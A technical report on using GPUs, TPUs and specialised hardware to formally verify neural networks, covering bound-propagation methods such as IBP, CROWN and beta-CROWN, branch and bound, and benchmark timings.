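# Hardware for the formal verification of large neural networks

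## What it means to verify a neural network, and why hardware matters

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing checks the network on only some of those inputs, so it can miss failures on inputs nobody thought to try. Engineers want such proofs where one wrong output could kill people, as in collision avoidance for aircraft. Researchers can produce them for small networks, but the computation needed grows steeply with the size of the network and of the input set.

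Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear algebra, which means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and the chips that train and run AI systems do this very fast. This report examines whether such chips, or one designed for the purpose, can make proofs about neural networks practical at the scale of modern systems. Proving that a chip's own design is correct is a different problem. *Formal Verification on Deep Learning Instructions of GPU* addresses it for a processor's instructions, and *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) addresses it for the software that hands work to the chip. Proving that a given computation took place is also a separate problem, since a bad network may have run exactly as its owner says it did.

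### Networks and specifications

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Within a layer, each neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, its bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The usual example is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early and influential paper on verification, write a whole layer as

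V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_{i−1} holds the values from the previous layer, W_i is a matrix of weights and B_i holds the biases. Training sets the weights and biases, and from then on the network is a fixed function f.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the one-neuron example f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Its graph is flat up to x = −½ and then rises in a straight line. Larger ReLU networks also consist of linear pieces joined at bends, but in more dimensions. Without the bends, the layers would collapse into a single matrix and verification would be easy. But each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations to consider. The general problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case.

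Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the verification problem in one line:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

Here X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. Together they form the specification. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute the specification for a given network, usually by looking for a counterexample, which is an x in X whose output violates ψ. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the specification.

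For an image classifier, take Albarghouthi's example of a handwritten 7, stored as 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Let X contain every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 0.1, and let ψ require that the network still answers "7". This property is local robustness, and the distance 0.1 is the perturbation radius, written ε. A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest, so the condition amounts to a positive margin between the right label y and its nearest rival. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the margin as

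h(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) )

and the task is to show that h(x) > 0 throughout X. A verifier can therefore succeed by finding any lower limit on h that is above zero. It does not need the exact minimum.

The resulting guarantee covers only one picture of a 7 and images close to it, not other people's handwriting. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can write down a formula for "recognises cats correctly", which is why people train networks for such tasks.

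Controllers often allow more meaningful specifications, because their inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

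Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, one of which covers an intruder coming head-on. The inputs in X have a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The condition ψ is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. Their verifier proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in a little under eight hours altogether.

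Some other properties did not hold. In one case, the verifier found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. In another, 35 networks violated a property about distant intruders, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have an apparently deliberate bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The error was in the specification, and more computing power cannot fix that.

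### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer when given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute guaranteed limits on the network's output and return "unknown" if those limits are too loose to show whether the property holds.

Even a complete method can take a very long time to reach an answer. Reluplex is complete, but it ran out of time on two of the ten ACAS Xu properties. For the property about the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, it left 4 of the 45 networks undecided. For the other, which covered nearly the whole input range of a single network, it reached no answer. Proofs of local robustness also took longer as X grew. At one test point, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about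 four hours, for a radius of 0.1. These networks have 300 ReLUs each. Faster hardware reduces timeouts directly, but it helps with loose limits only indirectly, by making it practical to run an analysis that needs more computation.

A verifier is worth having only if it is sound, so the field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. A program that implements a sound method can still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues found false proofs from three well-established verifiers, two of which shared a library that silently mishandled one type of layer. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

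### Why testing cannot replace a proof

Testing can refute a property with one counterexample, but it cannot establish a property over a set as large as X. Even if each pixel of the handwritten 7 were limited to 256 grey levels, it would have at least 26 admissible values, and the number of images in X would have more than 1,100 digits. If the network fails only where every pixel lies in the upper half of its permitted range, that region makes up one part in 2^784 of X, or roughly one in 10^236, and no feasible number of random tests would land in it.

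Good testers use attacks that search for failures instead of sampling at random. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in X and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest, while staying inside X. It finds many failures that random tests would miss. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it misses failures too. They trained 26 small networks, with inputs of only 10 to 75 numbers, to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers everywhere nearby. They then attacked each network from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and also ran AutoAttack, a package of several other attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the team measured it, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, so the regions the attacks had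 to find were very small.

The team built these networks with faults that are hard to find, so the experiment doesn't estimate how common such faults are in ordinary networks. But it does show that a long, well-designed attack can miss a real counterexample, even in a tiny network. Katz and colleagues drew the same conclusion about ACAS Xu, where 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faulty behaviour between the simulated points.

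### The hardware

An accelerator is a chip built for large matrix products. The two main kinds here are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others make, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Their designers have concentrated on multiplication and addition because neural networks use these operations most. According to Semiconductor Digest's *A Deep Dive into AI Chip Arithmetic Engines*, they make up more than 99% of the basic operations in a convolutional network, the classic design for images.

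An ordinary processor repeatedly fetches numbers from memory, does a calculation and writes the result back. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* compares this with how GPUs and TPUs work. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units working at once, but they still read their operands from registers or shared memory and store intermediate results there. A TPU avoids most of that traffic with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units wired directly to their neighbours. The chip first loads the weights into the grid. The data then flow through it in step, and each unit multiplies, adds and passes its result to the next unit, with no memory access until the product is complete. Recent TPUs use grids of 256 × 256, or 65,536 units. Jouppi, the TPU's lead architect, says the design uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. ReLU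 and other nonlinear functions run in a separate vector unit on the chip.

Numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, has a large effect on speed. The table shows this effect in the peak rates for one Nvidia Rubin GPU, launched in 2026. The 4-bit figures are from Tom's Hardware and the rest are from Wccftech.

| Bits per number | Trillion operations per second | Separate figure for matrix products |
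|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50,000 | |
| 16 | 4,000 | |
| 32 | 130 | 400 |
| 64 | 33 | 200 |

A network that recognises speech or writes text can tolerate coarse rounding, but a verifier can tolerate less, because a lower limit on the margin is invalid if rounding raises it above the true value. The 16-bit format that TPUs use for multiplication carries only two or three significant decimal digits. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, uses 32 or 64 bits. At those precisions, a Rubin GPU performs at most 400 trillion operations per second on matrix products, less than a hundredth of its advertised rate. Much of the recent growth in chip speed has come from 4-bit arithmetic, which does little for current verification methods.

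Memory sets two further limits, its capacity and its bandwidth, which is how fast data moves between memory and the chip's arithmetic units. Rubin has 288 GB of memory and moves 22 TB per second. Dividing the rates in the table by the bandwidth shows that, at 32 bits, each number fetched has to take part in about 70 operations, or the arithmetic units sit idle. Large matrix products easily meet that condition, but many other operations do not. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), concludes that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the limiting factor by itself, and that moving data often takes most of the time and energy.

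Memory capacity matters because a verifier stores its own data as well as the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up about 4 GB at 32 bits each.

Verification has largely moved to GPUs already. Entrants in the 2026 competition could choose between machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and one with many more ordinary processor cores. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a GPU, including the top eight. That GPU had 24 GB of memory, a twelfth of Rubin's, so better chips are available. But the remaining gap in network size is much larger than the gap in memory. An ACAS Xu network has around 13,000 weights, and a language model with 70 billion has about five million times as many.

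The move to GPUs also required a different kind of algorithm. Reluplex works through a long series of algebraic steps, each dependent on the one before, which would leave most of a GPU's thousands of parallel units idle. α,β-CROWN splits a hard problem into thousands of cases and, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe, computes limits for all of them together as batches of matrix products.

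## Bound propagation: how a proof becomes a chain of matrix products

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on every value in a network, layer by layer, until it has limits on the output. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero, the property holds. A tiny network is enough to show how the main methods do this and why some give tighter limits than others. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and computes

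y1 = x1 + x2

y2 = x1 − x2

z = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that z never exceeds 3.5, which is true because its maximum is 2. If y1 and y2 are both positive, z equals y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, z equals that one, which is also at most 2. This argument checks each combination of on and off ReLUs separately, and a network with 300 ReLUs has far too many combinations to check. Bound propagation covers all the combinations at once, but gives a looser bound.

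### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest method. It keeps one interval for each neuron, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, a positive weight contributes most when its input is largest, and a negative weight contributes most when its input is smallest. The verifier therefore splits W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write the new limits as

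l_y = W⁺ l_x + W⁻ u_x + b

u_y = W⁺ u_x + W⁻ l_x + b

These formulas take four matrix-vector products, but two are enough if the verifier stores each interval as a centre c and a half-width r. The new centre is then Wc + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the interval.

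In the example, y1 and y2 both get the interval [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 2], and adding them gives z the interval [0, 4], so IBP cannot prove that z stays below 3.5. z could reach 4 only if y1 and y2 both equaled 2, but y1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and y2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The intervals don't record that y1 and y2 depend on the same inputs. Albarghouthi gives a simpler case, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 IBP returns [−1, 1].

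The error compounds with depth. Suppose a network has no ReLUs and every layer computes the sum and difference of its two inputs, as the first layer of the example does. Two layers together double each input, so ten layers stretch [−1, 1] to [−32, 32]. IBP doubles the interval at every layer and arrives at [−1,024, 1,024], which is 32 times too wide, and running it on a faster chip would not narrow the interval.

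IBP has nonetheless remained important, because how loose its bounds are depends on the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bounds can be quite weak on networks in general but are tight on networks trained with a suitable procedure.

### CROWN: limits that depend on the input

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each output by a linear function of the network's input instead of by a fixed number. Linear layers keep these bounds linear, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. ReLUs are not linear, so CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines.

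The lines depend on the interval [l, u] of the neuron's input. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. In both cases a single line describes it exactly. The remaining neurons, with l < 0 < u, are unstable, and for them CROWN uses

α·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between this line and the ReLU.

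In the example both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is ½y + 1. Substituting it for each ReLU gives

z ≤ ½·y1 + ½·y2 + 2

Now y1 and y2 can be written out in terms of the inputs. Half of (x1 + x2) plus half of (x1 − x2) is x1, so

z ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen in IBP. The limit of 3 proves that z never exceeds 3.5. The limit is still above the true maximum because the upper line lies above the ReLU between its ends. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs return 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each.

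For a deeper network the verifier repeats the same substitution from the output back to the input. It starts with the weights of the last layer and keeps a coefficient matrix, which the papers call the A-matrix. Each row of this matrix describes one quantity to be bounded, as a linear function of the layer the verifier has reached. Going back through a ReLU layer, the verifier multiplies each coefficient by the slope of one of that neuron's two lines. The choice depends on the coefficient's sign. For a lower limit on the output, a positive coefficient needs the lower line and a negative coefficient needs the upper line; for an upper limit it is the other way round. Going back through a linear layer, the verifier multiplies the coefficient matrix by W. The biases and the constants from the lines accumulate in a separate term, d. For a network with m layers the result is

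f(x) ≥ A·x + d, where A = W_m D_(m−1) W_(m−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1

and each D is a diagonal matrix of the chosen slopes. This is the chain of matrix products that makes the method suit accelerators.

One step remains, which is to find the smallest value of A·x + d over all allowed inputs. If each input has its own interval, the answer is A⁺l + A⁻u + d, by the same reasoning as in IBP. For local robustness around an image x0 with perturbation radius ε, it becomes

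A·x0 − ε·(sum of the absolute values of A's entries) + d

so no search is needed here either. The formula is for a single row of A, and the verifier evaluates it for every row.

### Optimising the slopes

The example also shows that a fixed rule for α can make the lower limit too loose. Since u equals |l|, the rule sets both lower slopes to 1, and the lower limit on z becomes y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. But z is a sum of two ReLUs, so it cannot be negative, and IBP gave the correct limit of 0. If the slopes are α1 and α2, the lower limit is −2 times the larger slope, so setting both to 0 gives the exact answer.

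α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat each α as an adjustable parameter and use the same gradient methods that train neural networks. For a lower limit, the task is

maximise over α: the minimum over x in X of A(α)·x + d(α)

The inner minimum has the closed formula above, so the verifier can use it to compute the limit and work out how the limit would change with each α. It then moves every α a little in the direction that raises the limit, resets any α that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats these steps. Every choice of α in that range gives a true limit, so the verifier can stop at any point without making a proof wrong, though stopping early may leave the limit looser than necessary.

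This replaced a slower approach, in which verifiers handed the straight-line description of the network to a linear programming solver, a general tool for finding the best value of a linear function under linear constraints. Such solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU, and Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN computes limits one or two orders of magnitude faster. With the same intervals for the hidden neurons, the best possible slopes give the same limit as the solver. α-CROWN can give a tighter limit, because the hidden intervals depend on slopes in earlier layers and tighten along with the output. A linear programming solver has to treat those intervals as fixed to keep the problem linear.

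Optimisation doesn't lower the upper limit of 3 in the example. Both ReLUs enter z with a positive coefficient, so the upper limit uses only the upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. Proving that z is at most 2.5 would require splitting the problem into cases.

### Zonotopes

Some verifiers describe the set of possible values as a zonotope, a shape that generalises the parallelogram. They write every value in the network as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables e1, e2 and so on, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Because neurons share these variables, the verifier keeps track of how their values depend on one another, as CROWN does. The main difference is that the verifier works forward from the input and needs no backward pass.

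In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so y1 = e1 + e2 and y2 = e1 − e2. At an unstable ReLU, the version that Albarghouthi describes encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). It adds a new variable to cover the gap between them, with the coefficient u(1 − λ)/2. Here both numbers are ½, which gives

ReLU(y1) = ½ + ½·e1 + ½·e2 + ½·e3

ReLU(y2) = ½ + ½·e1 − ½·e2 + ½·e4

The sum is z = 1 + e1 + ½·e3 + ½·e4, which lies between −1 and 3. The table compares all the results.

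| Method | Lower limit on z | Upper limit on z |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 4 |
| CROWN with the default slopes | −2 | 3 |
| α-CROWN | 0 | 3 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

The zonotope gives a better lower limit than CROWN here, but CROWN's default slopes usually give better limits on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same parallel lines as the zonotope. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN proved robustness for a radius 26% larger on average.

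Applying a linear layer to a zonotope is also a matrix product, in which the layer's weight matrix multiplies a matrix with one column for each shared variable. Every unstable ReLU adds a column, so this second matrix grows with depth. Verifiers merge or drop some variables to limit its size.

### Counting the operations

In a network with m layers, n neurons per layer, and n inputs, an ordinary run on one input multiplies a vector by a matrix of n² weights in each layer, for a total of mn² multiplications. IBP needs two such products per layer, so it takes about twice as much computation.

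A backward pass for a single output limit takes about as much compute as one ordinary run, since the coefficient matrix has only one row. But before that pass can start, CROWN needs an interval for every hidden neuron to draw the lines. Taking these intervals from IBP, a combination known as CROWN-IBP, requires little compute, but the intervals are loose, which puts the lines further from the ReLU and makes more neurons count as unstable. Full CROWN instead treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output and runs a backward pass from there. The coefficient matrix then has n rows, one for each neuron in the layer, and every step back multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations.

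Layer k takes k − 1 of these steps. Summing over the layers gives m(m − 1)/2 matrix products for the lower limits and the same number for the upper limits, or m(m − 1)n³ multiplications in total. This agrees with the order of m²n³ that Zhang and colleagues state. The last column of the table gives the values of the formulas for a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons.

| Method | Multiplications | Compared with one ordinary run |
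|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | mn² | 1 |
| IBP | 2mn² | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP, one output limit | 3mn² | 3 |
| CROWN, limits for every neuron | m(m − 1)n³ | 6,144 |
| α-CROWN, 20 steps | at least 20·m(m − 1)n³ | at least 122,880 |

The figures for CROWN and α-CROWN assume that every neuron is unstable. Stable neurons don't need their own backward pass because their bounding lines are already exact, so the actual amount of computation is often much lower. Computing the gradients for α-CROWN adds to these figures.

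On a GPU, the gap between full CROWN and an ordinary run is smaller in time than in operations. An ordinary run on a single input uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. The Rubin GPU needs about 70 operations per number fetched to stay busy, so its arithmetic units would spend most of that run waiting for memory. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, by contrast, takes almost 700 operations per number moved. At Rubin's peak 32-bit rate, full CROWN on the seven-layer network would take about 0.2 milliseconds. Just reading the weights for an ordinary run would take a little over a microsecond, so the ratio in time would be about 170 instead of 6,144. These are ideal figures, but they explain why a method that needs thousands of times more arithmetic than running the network can still be practical.

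### What is a dense matrix product and what is not

The n³ term comes entirely from multiplying coefficient matrices by weight matrices. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every value from the layer before, this is a dense matrix product of exactly the kind accelerators are built for. The rest of the work has a different form:

- **ReLU layers.** The sign of a coefficient decides which line applies, so the choice can differ from row to row. With many rows, the chip has to multiply entry by entry instead of using one diagonal matrix. This takes only about n² operations, but it does little arithmetic for each number it moves, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.
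- **Convolutional layers.** Each neuron receives values from a small window of the previous layer. Written out as a matrix, such a layer consists mostly of zeros, and an ordinary dense product would waste both time and memory on them.
- **Selecting neurons.** To skip stable neurons, the verifier has to find the remaining rows and copy them into a smaller matrix. This is data movement with almost no arithmetic.
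- **Other nonlinear functions.** For smooth curves such as the sigmoid, the verifier finds the point where a line touches the curve by repeatedly halving a search range. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, functions of this type added about 20% to the running time.

The order of the steps also limits how much can run at once. The verifier can bound all the neurons of one layer in parallel, but it needs their intervals before it can start on the next layer. The steps of α-CROWN must also run one after another.

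*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) presents GPUPoly, a verifier that handles convolutional layers by working out in advance which earlier neurons can influence a given neuron. In a convolutional network, these neurons form a compact block. GPUPoly collects each block's coefficients into a small dense matrix and leaves out the zeros. It also drops a neuron's row from the calculation as soon as the bounds show that the neuron is stable.

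### Measured gains from GPUs

GPUPoly uses DeepPoly, a method equivalent to CROWN. DeepPoly already had a parallel CPU version, which Müller and colleagues ran on a 14-core CPU and compared with GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100 with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the median time per image. The networks in the last three rows were too large for the comparison and have only a GPU time.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Processor | GPU |
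|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 layers | 3,010 | ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms |
| Convolutional, 6 layers | 88,000 | ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms |
| Convolutional, 6 layers | 230,000 | for provable robustness | 309 s | 4.54 ms |
| Residual, 18 layers | 558,000 | against attacks | | 397 s |
| Residual, 18 layers | 558,000 | for provable robustness | | 16.9 ms |
| Residual, 34 layers | 967,000 | for provable robustness | | 34.5 ms |

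On the two ordinarily trained networks, the GPU was roughly 1,000 times faster. Part of that gain came from better software, because the older program stored its coefficients in a form that kept the processor from using its parallel arithmetic well. The speedup in the third row is 68,000 times, mostly because that network has few unstable neurons and GPUPoly could stop early on most images.

The paper's headline result, a proof for a network of almost a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds, is due just as much to training. The two 18-layer networks are the same size, but proofs for one took over 20,000 times longer than for the other. The network with the faster proofs was also verified over a radius about 16 times larger, but it labelled only 372 of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 823 for the slower one.

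CROWN-IBP, which does less computation, was even faster than GPUPoly on many of the networks, but it often proved nothing. On the smallest network in the table, it took 0.13 milliseconds per image, about a seventieth of GPUPoly's time. Of the 9,844 images that the network classified correctly, GPUPoly verified 7,291 and CROWN-IBP verified none. GPUPoly's proofs on this network all depended on the compute-heavy matrix products for the hidden neurons, which CROWN-IBP skips.

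More recent measurements show smaller gains. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a new C++ version of α-CROWN and compares it with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind α,β-CROWN. Both programs ran on 40 processor cores, then again with an Nvidia A100 GPU added. Each used 20 optimisation steps and had 300 seconds per problem. The table shows average times in seconds for six of the eleven benchmarks, which come from the 2025 verification competition.

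| Benchmark | Parameters | Luna, processor | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, processor | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 5.10 | 8.38 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 1.41 | 3.94 | 6.19 | 13.06 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4.26 | 2.80 | 5.30 | 7.70 |
| CORA (images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 8.37 | 5.25 | 9.53 | 11.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 44.88 | 13.32 | 136.59 | 25.37 |
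| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 18.63 | 14.45 | 45.03 | 21.22 |

Adding the GPU made Luna faster on five of the eleven benchmarks and auto_LiRPA faster on only two. The largest speedup in the averages was about fivefold, for auto_LiRPA on CIFAR-100. The averages understate the benefit on large networks because they exclude every problem that either program failed to finish. Without the GPU, auto_LiRPA ran out of time on 100 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and 12 of the 32 lattice problems, whereas both programs finished every problem with it.

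Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA on all eleven benchmarks, with or without the GPU, and the two tools' bounds were about equally tight. On small networks, much of Luna's lead comes from starting faster. Luna takes about half a second to start on a CPU, while auto_LiRPA takes almost five seconds, mostly to load Python and its libraries. Using a GPU also seems to add a fixed delay, about two seconds for Luna on the smallest networks.

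These times are for problems run one at a time, and a single ACAS Xu problem is far too small to keep an A100 busy. For networks of that size, a GPU becomes worthwhile once the verifier splits a problem into cases and bounds them in batches.

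## Branch and bound: the search that follows when bounds are too loose

In the two-input example, z never exceeds 2, but the best upper limit from bound propagation is 3, so a verifier that has to prove z ≤ 2.5 returns "unknown" after one pass. Branch and bound can settle such a question by splitting the problem into cases, or subproblems, and bounding each one separately.

### The algorithm

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the method as a loop around a list of open subproblems. At the start, the list holds only the original problem. The verifier then repeats three steps:

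1. Take a subproblem off the list and compute a lower limit on its margin by bound propagation.
2. If the limit is above zero, discard the subproblem, because the property holds everywhere in it.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and add two subproblems to the list, one in which the neuron's input is non-negative and one in which it is negative.

If no subproblems remain, the verifier has proved the property. If the lower bound is still negative in a subproblem where every neuron has a known sign, the property is false.

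For z ≤ 2.5 the margin is 2.5 − z, so the verifier needs an upper limit on z below 2.5. The whole problem gives 3, and the verifier splits on y1. If y1 is negative, ReLU(y1) is 0 and z equals ReLU(y2), which is at most 2. That settles the first case. If y1 is non-negative, ReLU(y1) equals y1, and the upper line for the other ReLU gives

z ≤ y1 + ½·y2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3

This is no better than before, so the verifier splits the second case again, on y2. If y2 is non-negative, z = y1 + y2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If y2 is negative, z = y1, which is also at most 2. The three remaining cases cover every input, so the property holds. The proof took five bound computations: one for the whole problem, two after the first split and two after the second.

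Splitting works because a ReLU whose input has a known sign needs no approximation. How well it works depends on which neuron the verifier picks. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes actual bounds for BaBSR's top few candidates and picks the best.

A verifier can also split the input set, for instance by cutting the range of one input in half. This shrinks the intervals inside the network and the error of every straight-line approximation. Input splitting suits controllers, which have few inputs. Halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 subproblems, but halving all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit gives 2^784, so verifiers usually split neurons for images instead.

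### β-CROWN: using the split conditions

A split adds a condition, such as y1 ≥ 0, that ordinary CROWN cannot fully use. When y1 and y2 are both non-negative, z equals 2·x1. CROWN minimizes this over the whole range of x1 and gets −2. But y1 + y2 also equals 2·x1, so z cannot be negative under the two conditions, and its true minimum is 0.

Older verifiers passed such conditions to a slow linear programming solver. β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, instead adds each condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier β that is at least 0. If y1 and y2 are non-negative, subtracting a multiple of either can only lower the result, so

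z ≥ 2·x1 − β1·y1 − β2·y2

is a true lower limit for any choice of β1 and β2. Writing y1 and y2 in terms of the inputs gives

z ≥ (2 − β1 − β2)·x1 + (β2 − β1)·x2

With both multipliers at 0, this gives CROWN's limit of −2. With both at ½, the limit rises to −1, and with both at 1, the inputs cancel and the limit is 0.

In a deep network, the change to CROWN's backward pass is small. Going back through one layer, CROWN replaces the coefficient matrix A with A·D·W, where D holds the slopes. β-CROWN replaces it with

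(A·D + βᵀS)·W

where S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron that a split has made non-negative, +1 for each that a split has made negative, and 0 for the rest. The extra work is one addition per split neuron. The verifier then improves all the α and β values together by gradient steps, as in α-CROWN. Wang and colleagues proved that the best α and β give the same limit as a linear programming solver that uses the same hidden intervals.

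The multipliers also expose impossible cases. Suppose the example had a third neuron, y3 = x1 + ½, and the verifier reached the case where y1 and y2 are non-negative and y3 is negative. No input satisfies all three conditions, because the first two require x1 ≥ 0 and the third requires x1 < −½. Setting β1 and β2 to some number t and β3 to 2t adds

−t·y1 − t·y2 + 2t·y3 = t

to the lower limit. Since t can be as large as the verifier likes, the limit rises above zero and the verifier discards the case. CROWN has no way to notice this. Branch and bound with CROWN alone is therefore incomplete, whereas with β-CROWN it is complete.

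### Many subproblems in one batch

Subproblems of the same network share the weights W and differ only in their slopes, multipliers and intervals. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in practice, verifiers compute the hidden intervals at the start and keep them fixed, because updating them for every subproblem would take far too much computation. Each subproblem then needs only a one-row backward pass for the output.

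The verifier can stack the rows of many subproblems into one matrix and multiply them by W together, since multiplying one row at a time would leave a GPU waiting for memory. For layers of 1,024 neurons, a stack of about 40 rows is enough to reach the 70 operations per number that a Rubin GPU needs to stay busy. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, auto_LiRPA can put hundreds of thousands of subproblems into one batch.

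Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with other verifiers on classifiers of small colour images, using 100 robustness properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table gives averages for two of the networks.

| Verifier | Base network: time | Subproblems | Timeouts | Deep network: time | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
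| GPU bound propagation without β | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the base network, the linear programming verifier handled one subproblem every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN with the same splitting rule handled about 2,250 per second, roughly 5,000 times as many. The average verification time fell only tenfold, partly because the one-hour limit cut off more than a third of the slower verifier's runs, which lowered its average. The slower verifier's figures also come from an earlier publication, so the machines may have differed.

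On the deep network, the GPU verifier without the β multipliers needed 2,455 subproblems on average, twelve times as many as β-CROWN with BaBSR. On the base network, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the number of subproblems by more than half.

Verifiers for ordinary processors divide the work differently. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, has a mode called split-and-conquer that divides the problem into subproblems and gives each one to a processor core with a time limit. If a core runs out of time, Marabou splits its subproblem further and allows more time for the new ones. The cores do not have to work in step, so each can run a long chain of dependent operations like those in Reluplex. This also makes it easy to spread the search over many machines. But each core works on one subproblem at a time, so a machine with 64 cores has 64 in progress.

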